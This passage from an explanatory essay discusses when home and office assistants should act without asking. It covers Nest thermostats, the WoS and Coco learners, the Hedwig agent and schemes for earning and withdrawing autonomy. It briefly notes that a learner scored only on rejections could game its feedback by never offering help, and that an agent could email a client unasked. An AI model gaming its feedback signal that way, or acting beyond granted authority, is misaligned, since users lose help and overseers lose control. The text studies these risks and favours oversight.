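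Training is the most obvious difference. Pilots take courses and pass tests before they fly an automated aircraft, and some also practise recovering from surprise. *Recovery from startle and surprise*, for example, reports a survey of 239 airline pilots about a recovery method they use at work. Someone who buys a thermostat gets a short set of instructions. Home automation therefore has to be far simpler than cockpit automation for its users to understand it equally well.

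Pilots also have the job of watching the aircraft, and a problem that went unnoticed for several minutes in a cockpit was already a bad result. Nest owners paid less attention once the novelty wore off. One woman discovered that the motion sensor had failed to detect her absence for several days during the hottest week of the summer.

People at home have more time than pilots to respond when automation surprises them. A pilot who has to abort a take-off has seconds to remember what the automatic throttle will do, while someone in a cooling living room can spend ten minutes looking for the right menu and only get cold. Findings from the cockpit therefore exaggerate the danger of starting a heating rule without asking, but they may understate the danger of emailing the client. Most of the surprises that the Dutch pilots reported never put the aircraft into an undesired state, whereas an email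 has its effect as soon as the client reads it.

Other people complicate matters in both cockpits and homes. Two pilots share their training and have formal roles, yet 37% of those in the Bureau of Air Safety Investigation survey said that a colleague had at some time failed to tell them something they needed to know for safety. People who share a thermostat may have neither common training nor formal roles. Yang and Newman found that other members of the household often used the Nest like an ordinary thermostat, so they were teaching it with every adjustment, perhaps without knowing that it could learn.

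### Remedies that might replace a question

A designer who wants an assistant to act without asking has to make its actions easy to notice, understand and reverse. This seems achievable for heating, although most of the evidence is about what goes wrong when designers don't do this.

**Notice** helps when the assistant makes changes that nobody commanded. The owner who had hosted his daughter complained that the Nest "doesn't tell you what it is doing". A message when a rule first runs, and whenever the assistant changes it, would address that complaint without a message every night. The simulator study also suggests that an assistant should announce failures openly. If the heating rule stops working, the assistant should do more than remove an icon from the app.

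Explanation helps correct a mistaken idea of what an automated system is doing. *Aiding Vertical Guidance Understanding* (Feary, McCrobie and colleagues, 1998) tested a cockpit display that described what the aircraft was doing, such as climbing, instead of naming the control mode. In a simulator, pilots did better after training in how the system guides climbs and descents, and better still when they also had the new display. No group used the display without the training, so the experiment doesn't show how much a display alone would help an untrained householder.

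Yang and Newman propose "incidental intelligibility", which means explaining a system in small pieces during things people already do. They found that owners wanted to understand the Nest only when something went wrong, so a manual or tutorial would reach few of them. If someone turns the heating up at 22:40, the thermostat could show "Lowered at 22:30 by your weekday rule". The ThermoCoach user who kept overriding a schedule she had accepted would have learned from such a message that the schedule was setting the temperature.

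**An activity record** lets people investigate a problem after they have noticed it. The Energy History did this well, but people gradually stopped reading it, so a record can't replace a notice. The record should also list what the assistant has learned, and from which adjustments. The family with the visiting daughter could then have found the week that misled the assistant.

Undo has to cover three things: tonight's temperature, the rule that changed it, and the evidence that produced the rule. If the assistant restores only the temperature, the heating will go down again tomorrow. If it also deletes the rule but keeps the evidence, it may create the same rule next month. The man whose Nest stopped learning seemed to have undone too much, because deleting a few settings appeared to disable a feature he wanted to keep. The label on an undo button should therefore specify what it will reverse.

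People also need to be able to find a way out of the automation under stress, which the pilots stuck in the approach mode couldn't do. Cathay Pacific's policy in the 1990s was for crews to return to basic modes immediately if the automation did something they hadn't requested or didn't understand. Similarly, a thermostat could have a button that stops every learned rule until morning.

**A trial period** limits how long an unwanted rule can run. In the earlier heating example, suppose the assistant runs the rule for five nights, asks whether to keep it, and drops it if nobody answers. If the user always answers, the trial is worth 43.75 minutes, one minute less than asking at the start. If the user ignores half of the questions about rules they would want, the trial is worth 22.4 minutes, compared with 22.25 for asking at the start. These differences are small, so a trial is worthwhile mainly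 if living with the cooler house makes people more likely to answer, or to answer correctly.

**Exception flagging**, another of Yang and Newman's proposals, lets a user mark an adjustment the assistant should not learn from. A button labelled "just for this visit" would have kept the daughter's preference out of the schedule. But people don't always know when they are doing something unusual. They may find it easier to judge a week later, and Yang and Newman could not say when an assistant should ask them to look back. A flag also affects only what the assistant learns, so it doesn't stop an established rule from running on the wrong night.

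All of these remedies require some of the user's attention. In Yang and Newman's remaining proposal, constrained engagement, designers accept this and aim for small amounts of thoughtful involvement spread over a long time. Yang and Newman thought the Nest mostly achieved this, because people enjoyed using it. They did not test any of their three proposals. In a home with dozens of such devices, these small demands could together take a lot of attention.

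### When nobody can take the action back

Undo works only if someone discovers the mistake before the harm becomes permanent. With the heating, there are usually several hours to do so, though undo can't restore the sleep of someone who woke up cold at 3 a.m. With the client report, the time may run out before the sender knows the email has gone. Most remedies then help only with the aftermath, unless the designer makes them take effect earlier.

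| Remedy | After the client has the report | If it comes before sending |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | The sender can apologise sooner | The sender can stop the email, if they see the notice in time |
| Explanation | The sender can trace the error | The sender can check where the figures came from |
| Activity record | The sender can see what the client received | A list of outgoing reports shows what is due |
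| Undo | The sender can stop next week's report | A delay lets the sender cancel this one |
| Trial period | Every mistake in the trial reaches the client | The assistant prepares drafts for a few weeks and sends nothing |
| Exception flag | The assistant won't learn from an unusual week | The sender can skip this week's report |

A live trial is the worst of these choices. If each unwanted run wastes 200 minutes of the user's time, the five-run trial that suited the heating has a net value of about −55 minutes, no better than starting the rule outright. A trial with drafts avoids that loss and gives the sender real examples to judge.

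The "undo send" button in some email programs works by holding the message back for a few seconds, not by recalling it after it is sent. If the sender has to check the email during that delay, the button saves little effort compared with a draft that waits for approval. It is also less safe, because however long the delay, the email still goes out if the sender misses the notice.

Designers can make some actions easier to reverse. An assistant can move old files to a folder for 30 days instead of deleting them, or place an order with a shop that allows cancellation until the goods leave the warehouse. It can also send a client a link to a report instead of an attachment, so that the user can correct a wrong figure after the email has gone, as long as the client hasn't already acted on it.

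## Learning from the user's reactions when to stop asking

When someone turns the heating back up ten minutes after a rule lowered it, they give the assistant evidence about the rule. Accepting a proposal, closing it or rewriting a draft also gives evidence. An assistant can use these reactions to learn what kind of help a person wants, which is a separate question from what the person will do next. For example, two people may both turn the heating down at 22:30, but one may want a rule and the other only a reminder.

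### What kind of help people want

In *User – Interface Agent Interaction*, Schiaffino and Amandi (2004) surveyed 42 people, most of whom had used experimental assistants for tasks such as managing a calendar or searching the web. No single default would have suited more than half of them. About 49% would accept unprompted warnings and suggestions but no unprompted actions, 27% wanted only warnings, 22% would accept all three, and 2% wanted nothing they hadn't requested.

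A settings screen would not fully solve this, because 40% couldn't name any situations in which they would clearly prefer one kind of help. Frequent ratings wouldn't either, because about 59% were willing to rate an assistant's help early on but expected to find it annoying later. About 90% were also more forgiving of mistakes at the start, so people will tolerate both an assistant's questions and its errors for only a limited time. Schiaffino and Amandi warn that an assistant that later asks for less feedback may miss changes in the user's interests.

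### How WoS learns from reactions

*Personalizing user–agent interaction* (Schiaffino and Amandi, 2005) presented WoS, an algorithm that learns whether to make a suggestion, give a warning or do nothing. Schiaffino and Amandi wanted to improve on fixed confidence thresholds like those in Kozierok and Maes's scheduler. A confidence score may reflect how often a suggestion succeeded, but not whether the user would have preferred a warning. The assistant also can't adjust a fixed threshold when the user's reactions change. Finally, Schiaffino and Amandi objected to using the same thresholds for every action and situation, though this objection only partly applies to the scheduler, which allowed separate thresholds for each kind of action.

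WoS records each situation, what the assistant did and how the user reacted. If the reaction is clear enough, it also records whether the help succeeded. In one example, the user schedules a meeting for a Saturday, and the assistant warns that an employee named Dean never has meetings on Saturdays. The user then asks for another date. WoS records the warning as a failure because the user wanted a suggestion.

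WoS then searches the records for association rules, which link a situation to a reaction. Another example has six records of warnings about clashing events. In three of them, both events were the user's own project meetings with employees, and each time the user asked for a suggestion. This gives the rule "when these meetings clash, the user wants a suggestion". Its support, the share of all records that match both the situation and the reaction, is 3/6, or 0.5. Its confidence, the share of records of that situation in which the user reacted that way, is 3/3, or 1. WoS keeps rules with a confidence of at least 0.8 and discards any that add little to a simpler one.

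Each remaining rule becomes a hypothesis, with a certainty score:

certainty = 0.8 × *S* + 0.15 × *F* − 0.05 × *A*

*S* is the rule's support, and *F* and *A* are the shares of the related evidence for and against the hypothesis. If the score is above 0.5, WoS treats the hypothesis as a fact and follows it. If all the related evidence is in favour, the rule about project meetings scores 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.55 and passes. WoS periodically checks its facts against new evidence, and any that fail become hypotheses again.

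This formula gives more weight to how common a situation is than to how consistent the user's preference is. In the same six records, the user twice accepted a warning about a clash with a meeting organised by the boss, and never asked for more. That rule also has a confidence of 1, but its support is only 2/6, so it can score at most 0.42. With these weights, no preference can become a fact unless it appears in about 44% of the records. WoS reduces the problem by keeping separate records for each kind of situation. An assistant that pooled all its records might never learn that someone wants to approve every email to a client, because it adjusts the heating far more often.

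Schiaffino and Amandi tested WoS with 30 users of a calendar program. Half the users had an assistant with WoS, and the other half had one without it. Over 14 sessions, the assistant with WoS more often gave the kind of help users expected, and it improved with practice. The paper gives no statistical test of the difference. The researchers also collected feedback after every action, which few people would provide at home. And since WoS never acted on the user's behalf, the test doesn't show when people would accept an automation they hadn't approved.

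### How Coco learns when to offer help

Coco, the desktop assistant in *Deep Personalization*, relies mostly on reactions that people give without being asked. A language model on the user's own computer reads recent screenshots and the accompanying clicks and keystrokes. It describes what the person is doing, infers their immediate goal and decides whether help would be worth an interruption. If so, a small pop-up describes the offer in a few words, and the full suggestion appears only if the user clicks "Help me with this". In the 2004 survey, 67% of people preferred to see a notice before the suggestion.

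Coco treats a click on a pop-up as a sign that the user welcomed the offer, and no click as a sign that they didn't. If it learned only from these signals, it could avoid every rejection by never offering anything, and would then get no more reactions to correct it. To prevent this, the model also searches its notes for moments when it should have offered help. It looks for signs such as the user repeating an operation, getting stuck or turning to another AI tool. It must cite at least three observations and then find an earlier moment when the need was already apparent. Coco's developers acknowledge that the user may not have wanted help at the moments this search finds.

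The two kinds of feedback treat silence differently. The instructions for the search tell the model never to infer a preference from silence alone, but Coco counts an ignored pop-up as a rejection even if the person had stepped away.

Coco can then turn what it learns into short written rules that guide its later decisions. One of the developers used it for a week and examined these rules. By the second day, Coco had learned that a visible "TODO" often meant help was welcome. By the fifth day, it had learned to help when the developer was filling in a "TODO" but to stay silent when they were scrolling through the document. By the seventh day, it also distinguished writing new text from adding material the developer had already checked and preferred to handle alone.

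### What Coco's score measures

Ten people used Coco for their everyday work for a week. The developers counted a thumbs-up as a hit, a rejected or ignored offer as a false alarm, and a request for help while Coco was silent as a miss. Precision is the share of offers that were hits. Recall is hits divided by hits plus misses. The F1 score combines them:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

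If Coco made ten offers, four of them hits, and missed four requests, its precision would be 0.4, its recall 0.5 and its F1 score 0.44.

Over the week, the users' average F1 score rose from 0.199 to 0.515. For a single user, 0.199 means about eight mistakes for every hit, and 0.515 means just under two. But six of the ten users scored zero on the first day because Coco had made them no helpful offers. If 0.199 was that day's average, the other four already averaged about 0.50, so most of the rise may have come from the six who started at zero. The study also had no comparison group using a version of Coco that didn't learn.

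Misses are hard to count as well, because people may want help without asking for it. If a user gave up on Coco and stopped making requests, its measured recall would rise.

F1 also doesn't count the times an assistant correctly stays silent, which affects the scores in the developers' larger test. In that test, a language model simulated four kinds of user at 1,000 moments from recorded computer tasks. Learning raised one small model's average F1 score from 0.19 to 0.48, but offering help at every moment would have scored 0.44. Accuracy, which does count correct silences, was 78% with learning and would have been about 35% with constant offers. Learning did little for simulated users who seldom wanted help. The F1 score stayed at 0.39 for one who wanted it at only ten of 285 moments.

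Both tests concern offers that a user can ignore. A false alarm produces only an unwanted pop-up, whereas a mistaken automation could send an unwanted email to a client, so neither test shows when an assistant can safely start an automation without asking.

### When nobody objects

An assistant can get a new reaction each time it makes an offer, but automating a habit removes much of the evidence that justified doing so. Before the heating rule existed, every evening the person turned the heating down was a sign that they wanted a cooler house. Once the rule turns it down for them, the log shows the heating going down every weekday whether or not anyone still wants it. If the assistant mistakes its own actions for the user's, the habit will seem to grow stronger each time the rule runs.

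The assistant then has only the absence of objections as evidence. The person may approve of the rule, may not have noticed it or may have given up correcting it. Salerno and colleagues found that how closely people monitor an agent depends on time and fatigue as well as on risk and trust, so the assistant could mistake silence during a busy month for approval.

People also differ in what they mean by silence. *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback* (Loftin, Peng and colleagues, 2015) classified 227 sessions in which people trained a simulated agent by rewarding or punishing its actions. In 125 sessions, people usually rewarded correct actions and said nothing about mistakes, so silence suggested that the agent was wrong. In 93, they usually responded to both. In only six did they usually punish mistakes and say nothing about correct actions, so that silence suggested approval.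 The paper's algorithms could infer a trainer's pattern and learn from silence too. But these trainers were watching the agent, and few people watch a thermostat or give it feedback when it is right.

In *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers*, Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) asked 26 people to judge moves in the video game Pac-Man. On average, people were silent 30% of the time. The learning program did better when it treated silence as approval, possibly because the moves were better than random ones, which made approval a reasonable guess. But telling people that silence would count as approval made their feedback less useful. On one of the two boards, the program averaged 413 points when people got neutral instructions, 371 when they were told silence would count as approval, and 354 with no teacher. An assistant that announces it will take silence as a yes might also get less useful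 feedback.

How much an assistant can learn from silence depends on how likely the user would be to object to something they didn't want. Suppose the assistant is 90% sure that someone wants the heating rule. If they would object to 80% of unwanted runs and never to wanted ones, one night without an objection raises the probability that they want the rule to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1 × 0.2), or about 98%.

Now suppose there is a 40% chance that this person would never object to an unwanted rule, because they don't know it exists or have given up correcting it. If they would otherwise object to 80% of unwanted runs, the assistant can be only 96% sure that the rule is wanted after five nights without an objection. Another hundred such nights would add almost nothing, because a person who would never object stays silent just as a person who approves does. With the client report, the sender may never see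 a mistake that the client sees, so the sender's silence is even weaker evidence.

The assistant could gather new evidence by leaving the heating alone one evening to see whether the person turns it down. But someone who relies on the rule may not think to check, so a warm evening wouldn't show that they no longer want it turned down. Asking directly is clearer but not fully reliable, since the rule-writers in Yan's experiment approved two thirds of the excess actions they were asked about.

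Drafting the client report avoids much of this problem. Every Friday the user sends, edits or deletes the draft, so the assistant keeps getting new evidence. A draft sent unchanged is still ambiguous, because the user may not have read it.

### Two designs for adjusting autonomy

*The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) proposes that an agent earn autonomy separately for each skill. To gain more, it needs a low and falling rate of corrections, and a person has to authorise the change. It loses autonomy automatically if corrections become too frequent or the situation is too unfamiliar. Making autonomy harder to gain than to lose suits habits, because an unnecessary question is usually less harmful than an unwanted action, such as emailing a client.

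Weber and Taneja recognise that a low correction rate may mean only that the reviewer has stopped checking, and they recommend occasionally planting errors as a test. If the assistant planted an error in a client report and the sender missed it, the assistant would have to keep the error from going out. Their formula also requires corrections to be rarer than they were three review periods earlier, so an agent that never needed correcting could never advance. Their pilot used a language model to score the quality of generated text, and did not test whether people grant or withdraw autonomy at the right time.

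*Hedwig*, by Shukla, Feng and colleagues (2026), describes a programming agent that learns from each approval and refusal. It scores a proposed action on 13 features, such as the size of the change and how often the user has refused similar ones. In a demonstration, Hedwig acted without interrupting if the score was above 0.90 and listed the action in an end-of-session summary. Between 0.20 and 0.90, it acted but flagged the action for review, and below 0.20 it asked first. Fixed prohibitions override the score, and a user can withdraw one permission without erasing the rest of what Hedwig has learned.

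Shukla and colleagues tested Hedwig on two small programming tasks, using invented histories of a cautious developer and a permissive one. For the cautious developer, it asked questions about six of 11 changes, including all four that a language model judge marked as needing one. For the permissive developer, it asked about four changes, though the judge marked none as needing a question. The test was a single run with no real users. Hedwig doesn't yet take into account whether a change is reversible.

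### An illustrative rule for gaining and losing autonomy

The rule below applies these ideas to the two habits. It is an illustration, and its numbers are invented.

| Step | Heating | Client report | What researchers have tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted proposals | After the user accepts three heating rules and keeps them for a month, the assistant asks for permission to try small changes unasked | After 12 accurate drafts, the assistant asks whether to draft reports for another client | People adopted proposed schedules in the ThermoCoach trial. Hedwig's loosening after approvals has been tried only on invented histories |
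| Limited trial | A new rule runs for five nights, with a notice on the first, and ends unless the user keeps it | The assistant prepares drafts for four weeks and sends nothing | No study described here tested this step |
| Reconfirmation | The assistant asks after one month, then after three, then once a year | The assistant asks every quarter | No study described here tested this step |
| Return to asking | The user reverses the rule twice in ten nights, or someone moves in | The recipient or spreadsheet changes, or the client reports an error | Weber and Taneja propose automatic withdrawal but have not tested it with users |

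After a user accepts proposals, the assistant only asks for more autonomy, and the user decides whether to grant it. The assistant should also be careful about extending permission from one area to another. Wu and colleagues found that about 85% of people were willing to allow either all or none of the data requests in the smart-home category, compared with 32–44% in shopping, finance and travel. The smart-home category contained only a lighting tool, which probably made consistency easier. Still, a user who has accepted three heating rules is more likely to accept a fourth than to accept an automated purchase.

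If the user doesn't respond during the trial, the rule ends, so someone who misses the notice doesn't end up with a permanent automation. Later requests to reconfirm the rule should include its record, such as "This rule ran on 22 evenings, and you reversed it once. Keep it?" Asking at longer and longer intervals suits the many people who tire of giving feedback, but the assistant may then take up to a year to discover that someone no longer wants the rule.

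If the user reverses the rule once, the assistant should restore the temperature for that night and leave the rule alone, since the user may just have a guest. After two reversals in ten nights, it is reasonable for the assistant to pause the rule and ask. If the user wants the rule but makes an exception one night in 20, the chance of two or more reversals in ten nights is about 9%. If the user now dislikes the rule on half of all nights and always reverses it then, the chance is 99%. If they notice only half of those unwanted runs, the chance falls to 76%, so the assistant will sometimes need more than ten nights to detect that the user's preference has changed.

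Users may also become more cautious after a mistake. In Wu and colleagues' study, 17% of people never chose "always share" when an agent requested only necessary data, compared with 26% when it also requested unnecessary data. An assistant that has just made an error should therefore not assume the user will still welcome the permissions it was about to request.

The assistant can change too. *Are You Still the Agent I Authorized?* (2026) examines whether an old authorisation remains valid after an agent's model, memory or task has changed. A heating rule set for 22:30 works the same way after a software update, so it can keep running. But permission to create new heating rules depended on the user's experience of how the old version chose them, so after a major update the assistant should go back to proposing new rules until the user renews that permission.

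The same paper distinguishes schemes in which an agent earns autonomy up to a fixed ceiling from those in which good performance can raise the ceiling. For the client report, a fixed ceiling could be a finished draft. After a long run of accurate drafts, the assistant might start drafting reports for other clients, but it would never send one without approval.
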